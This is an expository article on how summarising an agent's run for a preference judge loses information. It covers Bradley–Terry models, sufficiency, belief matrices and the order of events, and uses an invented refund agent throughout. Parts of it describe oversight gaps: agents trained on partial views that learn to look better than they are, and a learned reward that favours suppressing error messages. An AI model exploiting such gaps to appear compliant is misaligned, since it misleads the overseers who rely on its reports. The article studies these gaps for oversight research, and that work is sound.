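# What is lost when an agent's behaviour is summarised for a preference judge

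## Trajectories, summaries and the judges who compare them

An AI agent is a program that works on a task over many steps. It reads an input, such as a message, a web page or the output of a tool, then acts, reads the result and repeats until it stops. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), which picks each action and often writes out its reasoning first. For many agent tasks, nobody can write a formula that scores the work, so developers use a preference judge, a person or another model that compares two attempts and says which is better. Developers use these verdicts to rank and train agents, although the judge often sees far less of an attempt than the agent did.

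In an invented example, an online shop's agent handles refund requests. The agent can verify the customer's identity (V), check whether the order is eligible (C), pay the refund (R) and reply to the customer (A). The shop's one rule is that the agent must do both checks before paying. One run that follows this rule is V C R A.

### The full record and the view

A trajectory, or run, is the full record of one episode: what the agent observed, what it did, and any reasoning it wrote down, step by step. For agents that work in a web browser, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, write it as a sequence:

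o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ₋₁, (rₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁), oₙ

Each o is an observation (a screenshot of the page and two text versions of its structure), each a is an action, and each r is the agent's reasoning for that action. The sequence ends with an observation of the page as the agent left it. In the refund case, o₁ is the customer's message, a₁ is the identity check, and o₂ is the result of that check.

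The view is whatever part or version of the trajectory the judge receives. A summary is a view that is shorter than the trajectory and does not, in general, contain enough information to reconstruct it. By this definition, the string V C R A is already a summary, since it leaves out what the eligibility check returned and how the agent worded its reply.

### From two runs to a verdict

Comparisons of this kind came into deep reinforcement learning largely through *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. The paper's judges were contractors who were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and marked one as better, marked the two as equal,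 or declined to compare them. The researchers dropped any pair that a judge declined to compare.

LLMs now do much of this judging, and their verdicts can depend on which run comes first in the prompt. The usual remedy is to ask twice with the order swapped. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) has an LLM compare two websites with the help of a record of a person or program using each, and reports its average accuracy over both orders. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2025), Tu, Sun and colleagues turned runs of a simulated robot arm into text for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and discarded every pair on which its two answers conflicted. Its labels then agreed with the task's built-in reward 64.8% of the time, up from 58.2%. Chance agreement would be 50%.

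A verdict gives only a direction. To get from verdicts to a quantity that an agent can learn from, Christiano and colleagues used a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each run has a total value, its return G, usually the sum of the rewards of its steps. The larger the gap between two returns, the more often the judge picks the more valuable run:

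P(judge prefers run 1) = exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G₁ − G₂)))

Only the difference between the two returns affects the prediction, so adding ten to both changes nothing. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap in points between two players to predict each one's chance of winning. Suppose that V, C and A are worth 1 each in the refund case and R is worth 2. Then V C R A has a return of 5, V R A, which skips the eligibility check, has a return of 4, and R A, which skips both checks, has a return of 3. The formula predicts that the judge prefers the complete run to V R A 73% of the time and to R A 88% of the time.

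Christiano and colleagues made two further assumptions that bear on summaries. They gave early and late steps in a clip equal weight, and noted that one could read this as treating the judge as indifferent to when things happen. They also assumed that one answer in ten is random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

In practice nobody knows the rewards in advance, so a reward model, here a neural network that assigns a number to each step, learns them from the verdicts. For every comparison, training computes −log P for the run that the judge chose (a tie counts half for each side) and adjusts the network to reduce the total. If the judge chose V C R A over V R A and the network gives them equal returns, the loss is 0.69. If the network gives V C R A a return that is higher by 1, the loss falls to 0.31.

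The agent then produces new runs, the reward model scores their steps, and a standard learning algorithm shifts the agent towards actions that raise the total score. The judge next compares pairs of clips from the new runs. In this scheme, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the reward model supplied the rest.

Some recent systems skip the reward model. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM judge to compare every pair among four complete runs of the same task. Each run earns 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie, for a total between 0 and 3. The training reward uses this total directly, along with terms for format and length.

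### Why the judge gets less than the whole run

Human judgement is slow and expensive. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments with real people, contractors took three to five seconds to compare each pair of clips, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. By using clips, they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier researchers, who had asked for preferences between whole trajectories, for less than ten times the human time. Reviewing full runs is still laborious. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) recruited nine graduate students to label 931 runs by agents that operate smartphones, and two to four students reviewed each run.

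LLM judges are faster, but their use is charged by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. In the same study, a judge that received every screenshot used about 21,900 tokens per run. A judge with 48 small screenshots used 3,500, and one with only the last screenshot used about 1,000. Comparing runs in pairs multiplies the cost. The four runs of Agarwal and colleagues make six pairs, and the judge reads two complete runs for each pair, so one group of runs requires twelve readings.

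Models can also read only a limited amount of text at once, and their judgment may suffer well before that limit. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked judges to compare complete runs by agents that use software tools. Accuracy was fairly stable on inputs below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. The decline was steepest for judges that read both runs in one prompt, probably because that doubles the amount of text. The longest single input in the benchmark has just under 30,000 tokens, so the results above 32,000 must come from the longest pairs, and there are probably few of those. The judges, which include GPT-5, are also no longer the strongest available. *Trajectory Evaluator*, a documentation page for the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, recommends extracting only the tool use from a run to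 avoid overwhelming the judge's context.

### The summaries in use

Some summaries show unaltered excerpts from a run. Clips are an early example, and those used in 2017 lasted one to two seconds. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) used single observations instead. They drew these at random from within runs, showed an LLM two at a time and asked which showed more progress towards the goal. The Bradley–Terry formula then applies directly to the value of each observation, without summing over time steps.

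For phone agents, Wang, Gu and colleagues built a judge that receives the agent's actions and 48 screenshots, evenly spaced over the run and shrunk to at most 600 pixels on the longer side. They also tested it with the final screenshot alone. These judges mark each run as a success or a failure, so they are not strictly preference judges, but developers face the same choice of what to show them.

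Other summaries replace the run with something written about it. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, converted the outcome of an episode into a string, asked GPT-3 (an early OpenAI model) whether the outcome met the user's objective, and used the yes or no as a reward of 1 or 0. In one of their games, a player accepts or rejects a proposed split of money and the game ends, so the outcome is practically the whole episode. But in negotiations of up to 100 steps, a user might want a "stubborn" or a "versatile" style, so the example prompts had to contain the negotiation itself.

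A tally records how often each kind of event occurred but not when. Tallies are common in software for testing agents. Pydantic, which makes tools for Python programmers, offers an "any_order" score that compares the agent's tool calls with an expected list and ignores their order. The score is F1, which combines precision (the fraction of the agent's calls that match the list) and recall (the fraction of the listed calls that the agent made). If the shop expects V, C, R and A, a run that pays first and checks afterwards, R V C A, gets a perfect 1. Pydantic's order-sensitive alternative uses the longest sequence of expected calls that appears in the right order, here V C A, and gives the same run 0.75. LangChain, another maker of agent software, has an "unordered" mode for developers who care only that the agent called the correct set of tools.

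Preference judges seldom receive a pure tally. The nearest case is *MisoDICE* (2025), in which GPT-4o compares two StarCraft battles. Its prompt mixes counts with snapshots, giving the number of deaths on each side along with remaining health, positions and weapon cooldown times. The method follows *O-MAPL* (2025), where agents trained on GPT-4o's labels won more often in most StarCraft tasks than agents trained on labels from a simple rule. This is some evidence that such a summary can be good enough for a battle game, though the comparison did not include a judge who had watched the battles.

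Written accounts come in several forms. In NNetNav, a web-agent judge that Lù and colleagues tested, one LLM describes how the page changed between steps. A second LLM reads the descriptions and rates the run from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or more counts as success. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), LLM judges compare short texts that describe what a simulated moon lander did from a given point on, including physical quantities, engine use and the outcome. An account can also accompany the record it describes, as in *AgentLens* (2026), where the judge of coding agents gets both trajectories and a written review of each.

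The last type is the agent's own closing message. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* describes a "final response evaluation", which uses the agent's final output to assess whether the agent achieved its goal. Evaluating the path to that output is a separate option.

Applied to the refund run V C R A, the eight types would give a judge roughly the following.

| Summary | What the judge of the refund run gets |
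|---|---|
| Short clip | Two neighbouring steps, such as the eligibility check and the payment |
| Outcome as a string | "Refund paid, customer answered" |
| Single observation | One screen from somewhere in the run, such as the result of the identity check |
| Tally | V: 1, C: 1, R: 1, A: 1 |
| Final screen | The order page after the refund and the reply |
| Sampled screenshots | Every second screen, in order |
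| Written account | A few sentences by another model about what the agent did |
| Closing message | The agent's reply to the customer |

### Coarse labels and coarse views

A summary compresses what the judge sees, which is easily confused with compression of the judge's output. Write φ(τ) for the judge's view of a run τ, and J for the judge. The judge's verdict, or label, on two runs is J(φ(τ₁), φ(τ₂)). The view is coarse when φ discards much of the run. The label is coarse when J has only a few possible answers.

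The people who annotated web runs for Lù and colleagues worked from nearly full records but gave coarse labels. They went through the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and could open the website if the screenshots were not enough. They then answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating itself. NNetNav's judge is closer to the opposite case, because it gives one of five ratings to a run that it receives only as another model's descriptions. A judge that is given one screenshot and answers "success" or "failure" combines a coarse view with a coarse label.

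Detail lost in the judge's verdict needs a different remedy from detail missing from what the judge reads. Agarwal and colleagues also tried a judge that read each complete run separately and labelled it appropriate or inappropriate. Their training method learns from differences within a group of runs, so when all four runs got the same label, the agent had nothing to learn from the verdicts. Asking the judge to compare runs in pairs can distinguish two acceptable runs when only one bases its answer on what the tools returned. This changes the question put to the judge but not the evidence it sees. Process supervision also gets finer labels from the same record by asking about single steps, whereas outcome supervision depends only on how a run ended.

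A finer rating scale may add no information when the judge sees only a coarse summary. For example, a judge who sees only the totals from a run of refunds can score the agent out of a hundred instead of answering yes or no, but the score will still not depend on whether the agent paid before it checked.

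## When two different runs look the same to the judge

A judge who works from summaries must treat two runs alike whenever their summaries match. If φ(τ₁) = φ(τ₂), the judge gets the same input in both cases, so for any third run τ₃:

P(judge prefers τ₁ to τ₃) = P(judge prefers τ₂ to τ₃)

When two runs look the same to the judge, individual verdicts on them can still differ, because people are inconsistent and LLMs pick their words partly at random, but the average verdict must be the same. In the refund shop, a judge who sees only tallies will therefore favour R V C A, which breaks the rule, as often as V C R A.

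### An exact definition of loss

Whether such a tie does any harm depends on the purpose of the verdicts. Let v(τ) be the value of a run for some purpose. The summary φ loses nothing for that purpose if and only if all runs that share a summary also share a value:

φ(τ₁) = φ(τ₂) implies v(τ₁) = v(τ₂)

A summary φ keeps all the information needed to work out a value v only if some function g gives that value from the summary alone, so that v(τ) = g(φ(τ)) for every run τ. The tally is enough if the shop only wants to know whether the customer got the money, because that happened exactly when the count of R is at least one. But the shop can't always tell from the tally whether the agent kept the rule, since V C R A and R V C A have the same tally and the agent kept the rule in only one of them.

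The definition also depends on which runs can occur. If the payment software blocks payment until both checks are done, R V C A never happens and the tally is harmless for judging compliance too. More worryingly, a summary that loses no information about today's agent can start to lose some when training produces an agent that behaves in new ways.

To measure the loss, suppose the shop values a refund with both checks at 1, a refund without them at −1, and an escalation, in which the agent hands the case to an employee, at 0.5. The summary reads either "refund paid" or "escalated". If the agent checked 90% of its refunds, the average refund is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The variance of the value among refunds is 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 1.8² = 0.36. This variance is the mean squared error of a judge who sees only "refund paid" and makes the best possible guess, which is the average. It would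 be zero if all refunds had the same value.

### What statistics and information theory add

The corresponding idea in statistics is the sufficient statistic, which goes back to Ronald Fisher's work in the 1920s. A summary φ(τ) is sufficient for an unknown quantity θ if, for someone who has the summary, the rest of the data has nothing more to do with θ:

P(τ | φ(τ), θ) = P(τ | φ(τ))

The number of heads in a hundred independent tosses is sufficient for the bias of a coin because, once that number is known, every order of heads and tails is equally likely whatever the bias. A judge who reasons correctly reaches the same beliefs about an unknown quantity θ from a sufficient summary as from the full data. If θ is the value of the run, the full record determines it, so a sufficient summary must too. In that case, sufficiency is equivalent to the definition above.

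But θ can also be a fact about the agent, such as how often it skips the eligibility check. A count of skipped checks over a hundred independent cases is then sufficient, even though it doesn't show which cases went wrong. Such a summary can therefore be good enough to rank two agents but useless for ranking two of their runs.

The data processing inequality limits what any later step can recover. It uses mutual information, I(X; Y), which is the average number of bits by which knowledge of Y reduces uncertainty about X. If the summary depends on θ only through the run, and the verdict depends on the run only through the summary, then:

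I(θ; verdict) ≤ I(θ; φ(τ)) ≤ I(θ; τ)

The second inequality becomes an equality exactly when the summary is sufficient. If the agent checks 90% of refunds, the full record of a refund carries 0.47 bits about whether the agent checked that one, and the words "refund paid" carry none. A better prompt or a larger model cannot recover that information from the summary. A judge who looks up the order in the shop's database could recover some of it, because the inequality assumes that the judge has no other source on the run. The inequality also sets only an upper limit, and the judge has to use the view correctly to reach it.

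Bits do not measure stakes, however. A summary can drop very little information and still drop the one fact that a decision turns on. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell compared sources of information by the decisions they support. A source Y is a garbling of a source X if someone who has X could produce Y by a fixed procedure M, possibly a random one, without knowing θ:

P(y | θ) = Σₓ M(y | x) P(x | θ)

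Blackwell proved that Y is a garbling of X exactly when X is at least as useful as Y in every decision problem, whatever the decision maker's goals and prior beliefs. A summary is a garbling of the full record by construction. So for any payoff u that depends on a choice a and on θ:

max E[u(a(τ), θ)] ≥ max E[u(a(φ(τ)), θ)]

Each maximum is over all rules for choosing *a* from what the judge sees, so the comparison assumes that the judge makes the best use of either view. Suppose the judge must keep either a refund run or an escalation run. With the summary, the best rule is to always keep the refund, which gives an average value of 0.8. With the full record, the judge can keep the refund if the agent did the checks and the escalation otherwise, which gives an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

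Blackwell's ranking is only partial, so there is no general ranking of summary types from best to worst. The tally shows how many identity checks the agent made and the final screen shows how politely it replied, but nobody can work out either one from the other. The guarantee in favour of the full record also holds only for ideal judges. Real judges can do worse with more material, as LLM judges did on very long inputs.

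### How the judge fills the gap

A judge who reads "refund paid" can value the refund only by relying on a belief about what probably happened. Suppose the judge believes that the agent checked 90% of its refunds. The judge then values every refund at 0.8, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.8 − 0.5))) = 0.57 that the judge prefers a refund to an escalation. The same formula gives the figures for a judge who sees the full run.

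| What the judge sees | Value the judge assigns | Chance of preferring it to an escalation |
|---|---|---|
| "Refund paid" | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| Full record of a checked refund | 1 | 0.62 |
| Full record of an unchecked refund | −1 | 0.18 |

The summary slightly lowers judges' preference for the checked refund and greatly raises it for the unchecked one. If the belief is accurate, judges who see the full run would prefer refunds to escalations 57.8% of the time overall, compared with 57.4% for judges who see only the summary. A developer who monitored only that overall rate would probably not notice the problem.

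The judge's belief about the agent can also decide the verdict. A judge who thinks the agent checked 60% of refunds values each refund at 0.2 and prefers it to an escalation only 43% of the time. The judge would have to believe the agent checked more than 75% of refunds to prefer the refund more often than not. Two judges with the same values and the same summary can therefore disagree purely because they expect different things of the agent, and a reader couldn't tell from their labels that they don't disagree about what matters.

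The judge's beliefs also go out of date. If the agent becomes careless and checks only half of its refunds, a judge who sees the full run would prefer refunds 40% of the time. The judge who sees only the summary has no reason to change the old belief and would still prefer them 57% of the time.

### The belief matrix

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general mathematical model of this kind of judge. The paper is about human evaluators, but the algebra applies to any judge who fits the assumptions. A run is a sequence of states of the environment, s₀, s₁, …, s_T, and the judge sees a sequence of observations, o, instead of the states themselves.

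- G(τ) is the true return of the run τ. It says how much the judge would value the run with full knowledge of it.
- B(τ | o) is the probability that the judge, after seeing o, gives to the run τ. The matrix B collects these numbers, with one row for each possible view and one column for each possible run. Every row adds up to 1.
- B·G is the list of values that the judge assigns to views. Its entry for o is the average return under the judge's belief, Σ B(τ | o) G(τ).
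- β is a positive number for how closely the judge's choices follow these values. With β = 1, the choice rule is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to believed values.

The judge then prefers view o to view o′ with probability

P(o preferred to o′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[(B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)]))

For the refund shop, B looks like this.

| View | Checked refund | Unchecked refund | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
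| "Refund paid" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| "Escalated" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With returns G = (1, −1, 0.5), the product B·G is (0.8, 0.5), the two values that the judge compared above.

The judge may form these beliefs by applying Bayes' rule to a prior idea of how the agent behaves, but the main results hold for any beliefs. Lang and colleagues also consider an ideal judge, which they call unrealistic, who knows the agent's exact policy and how the environment works, and who reasons perfectly. This judge's values equal the true ones when averaged over the agent's runs, but they can still be wrong for individual runs. In the shop, an accurate 90% belief that a refund was checked gives the correct mean of 0.8, but the judge still overrates each unchecked refund by 1.8 and underrates each checked one by 0.2.

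### What unlimited comparisons leave open

A learner is an algorithm that tries to work out G from the judge's verdicts. Even with unlimited comparisons of every pair of views and exact knowledge of B and β, it may be unable to find G. Lang and colleagues worked out precisely what it cannot learn about G.

Their answer needs one more symbol, Γ (gamma), for the map from rewards to returns. If each state s has a reward r(s), then

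(Γ·r)(τ) = r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … + γᵀ r(s_T)

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 the return is a plain sum. The image of Γ, written im Γ, is the set of all return functions that one can get in this way, by adding up rewards of states. The kernel of B, written ker B, is the set of all return functions G′ with B·G′ = 0. These are changes to the values of runs that cancel out, view by view, under the judge's beliefs.

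The theorem is that a return function G̃ fits all of the judge's choice probabilities if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ and c a constant

The constant is harmless, because it changes no ranking. Lang and colleagues call the set ker B ∩ im Γ the ambiguity.

Different gaps in value always give different choice probabilities, so the verdicts determine the differences between entries of B·G and nothing else. Two return functions therefore produce the same verdicts exactly when B·G̃ and B·G differ by a constant. Each row of B sums to 1, so B leaves a constant unchanged, and we can subtract the constant from G̃ itself. The remaining difference G̃ − G averages to zero under every row of B, so it is in ker B. It is also in im Γ, because both return functions are sums of rewards.

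In the shop, ker B consists of all changes of the form (x, −9x, 0), which add x to the return of a checked refund and subtract 9x from that of an unchecked one. Taking x = −1 turns the true returns (1, −1, 0.5) into (0, 8, 0.5). An unchecked refund now has the highest return, but "refund paid" is still worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, so every verdict stays the same. If the environment has separate states for paying with and without the checks, rewards can produce either set of returns, so im Γ does not rule out the changed one.

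When the judge sees everything, B is the identity matrix and its kernel contains only zero, so comparisons determine the return up to a constant, as earlier work had established. But when each run has one fixed view and at least two runs share a view, B has more columns than rows, so its kernel contains nonzero vectors. For a judge who follows Bayes' rule and considers every run possible, k runs with the same view add k − 1 independent directions to ker B. The four steps V, C, R and A have 24 possible orders, all with the same tally, so this tally adds 23 directions. Comparisons then determine the return up to a constant only if im Γ excludes the directions in ker B.

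### A case with ambiguity and a case without

Lang and colleagues give two small examples in which an agent installs software and the judge reads the log. In one, the agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on graphics chips. It can install CUDA normally or with a command that suppresses error messages. If the installation succeeds, the log is the same either way, and the true return is 11.

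Suppose the judge believes that the agent used suppression in half of the successful installations. Returns of 111 for success with suppression and −89 for success without it also average 11, so they fit every verdict. An agent trained on those returns would learn to suppress errors, even though the learner had a perfect model of the judge.

By the definition of loss, the log omits nothing that matters about these two successful runs. They are equally good, and the judge values them correctly. But the learner has only the verdicts, so it cannot distinguish "11 and 11" from any other pair with the same average. A summary can therefore be good enough for a judge who knows what matters but not for an algorithm that has to learn it from the verdicts.

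In the other example, the agent installs Python and can then choose to install NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation adds nothing to the log, while a failed one adds an error. A log that mentions only Python could therefore have come from a run where the agent stopped after Python or one where it also installed NumPy successfully. Every other run produces a unique log.

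Here the ambiguity vanishes, because the learner can calculate the value of stopping from runs that the judge can identify:

G(Python, then stop) = G(Python, then failed NumPy) + G(stop at once) − G(failed NumPy without Python)

All runs have the same length, and both sides of the equation contain the same states the same number of times. Once the learner has the value of stopping, it can subtract that run's share from the value of the ambiguous log to get the value of the silent success.

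The calculation works only because returns are sums of rewards, which requires that a failed NumPy installation lowers the return by the same amount with or without Python. If the value of a step depends on what came before, as it does under the shop's rule about checking before paying, the states have to record that history. Every distinction this adds makes im Γ larger and may bring the ambiguity back. A learner that scores V, C, R and A separately and adds up the scores faces no ambiguity among the 24 orders only because it cannot represent the rule.

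The learner also needs the right B, which nobody has in practice. Lang and colleagues prove that where there is no ambiguity, a small error in B causes only a small error in the inferred return. How small depends on B, which has to be known more precisely when judges give a possibility little attention. In the NumPy example, a silent success is worth 5 more than stopping. If the judge gives it a probability of 0.5 and the learner assumes 0.45, the learner infers a gap of about 5.6. If the judge gives it 0.1 and the learner assumes 0.05, the learner infers a gap of 10, twice the true value.

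Lang and colleagues also simulated four settings of these two examples with an artificial judge, and gave the learner the judge's exact choice probabilities. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which assumes the judge saw the whole run, did not find the best policy in any of them. A learner that used the correct B found it in three. The exception was a CUDA setting where ambiguity remained. The learner succeeded in another CUDA setting despite the ambiguity, which they attribute to luck. These simulations are a proof of concept in environments with only a handful of states, so they give little idea of how well the method would work on real agents.

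Modelling the judge's beliefs, B, does not always improve the result. If all runs with the same view are equally valuable, ordinary RLHF gives them the right value by default. For a learner that uses B, other ways of dividing value among those runs also fit the verdicts, and without a further rule it may settle on one that is badly wrong. Lang and colleagues construct such a case. They also prove that agents trained with ordinary RLHF on partial views can learn to look better than they are, but the ambiguity exists before any agent adapts to the judge.

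### From beliefs about runs to beliefs about features

Few judges hold a probability for every possible run; they are more likely to think that the agent "probably checked", or that its code "looks safe". In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) rebuilt the model around such features. Each run τ has a list of true feature strengths λ(τ), and each view o has a list ε(o) of the strengths that the judge believes are present. The judge attaches a reward to each feature. The true value of a run is the sum of these rewards weighted by λ(τ), and the judge's rating of a view is the same sum weighted by ε(o). In the main theory, the judge reports this rating as a number, which is more informative than a comparison. An appendix covers comparisons in a special case.

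The ambiguity is now whatever one can change in the feature rewards without changing any rating, translated into returns. A sufficient condition for it to vanish is that the believed features span the true ones: one can write every λ(τ) as a weighted sum of the lists ε(o), with negative weights allowed. In the refund shop this fails, because every refund has the same view and so the same mixture, 0.9 checked and 0.1 unchecked. Suppose the summary also gives the size of the refund, and the judge believes that the agent checks 90% of small refunds but only 60% of large ones. The judge then rates small refunds at 0.8 and large ones at 0.2. If size itself has no value, the learner has two equations for two unknowns:

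0.9x + 0.1y = 0.8
0.6x + 0.4y = 0.2

The solution is x = 1 for a checked refund and y = −1 for an unchecked one. The learner recovers the value of the checks even though the judge never saw whether the agent did any.

The paper's example uses four pieces of program code and four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The judge sees each piece in full but overlooks a vulnerability in one of them. Since the judge never believes a vulnerability is present, the ratings contain no information about how the judge values vulnerabilities, and a return function that rewards them fits the feedback perfectly.

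Lang and Forré then add a fifth piece of code, in which the judge notices the vulnerability. This removes the ambiguity, although the judge still misses the other vulnerability. Judges do not have to catch every fault, as long as there is some view in which they suspect each kind of fault. However, the learner has to know which vulnerability the judge missed. Otherwise, the learner sees two pieces of code with identical true features and different ratings.

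Nobody can list every feature a judge uses. Lang and Forré therefore require only a model that "covers" the true one, meaning that it can represent every combination of returns and ratings that the true model can. A covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true model. If it leaves none, it gives the correct returns.

They illustrate this with a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The correct behaviour is to press when the hand is on the button, but the judge sees the scene from one side and cannot tell how far away anything is. A learner that allows any reward for pressing can add 1 for a press in one position and subtract 1 for a press in its mirror image. These changes cancel in every view, so the ambiguity remains. It disappears if the learner assumes that mirror images are worth the same. Accurate prior knowledge about what the judge values can make up for some of what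 the view leaves out.

In practice, they propose to take the features from the internal activations of a large AI model, on the grounds that human concepts often correspond to simple linear patterns there. One version of the model would read what the judge sees and imitate the judge's understanding of it, for instance because it was told to think like a typical human evaluator. A linear function would be fitted to predict the judge's ratings from that version's activations. The unmodified model would then read full runs, and the same function would score them from its activations.

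The proposal is simpler when the view lacks information that no reader, however capable, could recover. The same model can then read both views and runs, and the method is ordinary RLHF except that during training the reward model gets only what the judge saw. Lang and Forré did not test any of this, and they describe imitating the judge as the most speculative part.

Even a perfect imitation would not fix the original refund summary, because "refund paid" always gives the model the same mixture of checked and unchecked refunds. In theory, showing the judge some checked refunds in full would be enough. Once the learner has the value of a checked refund, it can calculate the value of an unchecked one from the judge's rating of the summary.

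## The order of events

Reordering the events of a run does not change the count of each event, so a judge who sees only counts cannot distinguish V C R A from R V C A.

A standard formula gives the number of runs behind a tally. If a run of n events contains n₁ events of one kind, n₂ of another and so on up to k kinds, the number of distinct orders is

n! / (n₁! × n₂! × … × n_k!)

Suppose a coding agent reads a file four times, makes three edits, runs the tests twice and submits its work once. The ten events can occur in 10! / (4! × 3! × 2! × 1!) = 12,600 orders. If all are equally likely, a tally of the events leaves out log₂ 12,600 ≈ 13.6 bits of information about their order. Real agents usually read before they edit, so some orders are much more common and the average loss is smaller.

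Most of those bits would not interest anyone. A reviewer may only want to know whether the agent ran the tests after its last edit and before it submitted. It does so in 1,050 of the 12,600 orders, or one in twelve, and the answer carries 0.41 bits. In the refund shop, the agent keeps the rule in 8 of the 24 orders of V, C, R and A.

### When counts are enough

Suppose the value of a run is the plain sum of the values of its events. Addition gives the same result in any order, so one can group the events by kind:

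G = r(e₁) + r(e₂) + … + r(eₙ) = n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + … + n_k r_k

Here e₁ to eₙ are the events in order, and r₁ to r_k are the values of a single event of each kind. Given these values, the right-hand side depends only on the counts, so the tally loses nothing in the sense defined earlier. For example, if V, C and A are worth 1 each and R is worth 2, the sequences V C R A and R V C A both have a return of 5.

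The derivation requires that an event's value depends only on its kind, that early and late events count equally, and that the tally includes every kind of event that has any value. Value doesn't have to be a sum of step values, though. For example, a judge can check a limit of two refunds per customer from the counts for each customer.

### What makes order matter

The derivation fails for the refund rule because the rule requires both checks to come before a payment. A payment is worth 2 to the shop after the checks and perhaps −1 before them, so no single value for R is right.

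Discounting also makes order matter, but it may favour the wrong order. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return of V C R A is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.729 = 4.25, while that of R V C A is 2 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 4.44, because the agent collects the largest reward sooner. A designer could reverse this by setting the reward for paying to −1, which gives 1.82 for V C R A and 1.44 for R V C A. But an agent that did both checks, replied and never paid would then get a higher return, 2.71.

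Order matters more when a step can't be undone. An agent that backs up a database and then wipes it has the same tally as one that wipes the database and then backs up the empty one. If a shop can cancel a refund within an hour, though, a check made five minutes after the refund is still of some use.

The order of events can also help predict how an agent will behave. Suppose an agent handles 20 refunds and skips the checks in five of them. If those were the first five, the problem may be over, but if they were the last five, it may be getting worse. If there is such a trend, the count of skipped checks is not enough to judge the agent.

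### Counting an order as an event

The simplest fix is to add "refund before checks" to the tally as a separate event. V C R A then has a count of 0 for this event, and R V C A has a count of 1. If each such event is worth −3, the returns are 5 and 2, and both can again be computed from the tally.

However, someone has to think of the rule first. With k kinds of event, there are k(k − 1) possible rules of the form "X before Y", which is 12 for the refund agent and 380 for an agent with 20 tools. For the agent with 20 tools, there are another 6,840 possible rules about three events in a row.

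To score a payment, the counter must also record which checks the agent has already done. There are four possible combinations for two checks and 1,024 for ten. The counter must also record which customer each check was for. Otherwise, it would pass an agent that verifies one customer and then refunds another, because a check did come before the refund.

### What step-by-step rewards cannot express

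A reward model that scores one step at a time can also miss the order of events, even when the judge saw the whole run. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, not on the earlier history. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, it proves that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

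One example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all others.

To see why, suppose the refund agent sends two messages, each in English or French, and the shop accepts either language as long as the agent doesn't switch. Let the first message earn x_E or x_F, depending on its language, and the second y_E or y_F. The two consistent runs are worth x_E + y_E and x_F + y_F, and the two mixed runs are worth x_E + y_F and x_F + y_E, so both pairs have the same total. If the consistent runs share the highest possible value M, the mixed runs add up to 2M, and since neither can exceed M, both must equal M. The two consistent runs therefore can't both be optimal unless the mixed runs are too. Abel and colleagues give an example with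 the same structure, in which the agent must choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states.

Such tasks are not rare, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no Markov reward that fitted them. The share of sets with a fitting reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or establish that none exists.

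The result depends on what counts as the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that Abel and colleagues hold the state space fixed and assume only that it is rich enough to predict what the environment does next. Such a state can still omit information needed for evaluation. The payment software may work the same way whether or not the agent did the checks, so a model of the software need not record them. If the state also records the language of the first message, a Markov reward can penalise a switch to another language.

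The reward could instead depend on the whole history, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with length. With four kinds of event, there are about a million possible sequences of ten events. Abel and colleagues cite this growth as a reason to doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning. The growth is less of a problem for a large neural network that reads the full run, because it need not learn a separate value for each sequence, but it still needs verdicts that reflect the order of events.

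Such rewards have limits besides their lack of memory. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines other kinds of task, including those with several objectives and those where the designer cares about risk. It also notes that Abel and colleagues proved their result with counterexamples and did not give exact conditions for when a Markov reward exists.

### Clips and what lies outside them

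A clip preserves the order of its events but not their position in the run. The clip C R could come from V C R A, which is fine, or from C R V A, in which the agent verified the customer's identity after paying. The judge also doesn't see what happened after the clip.

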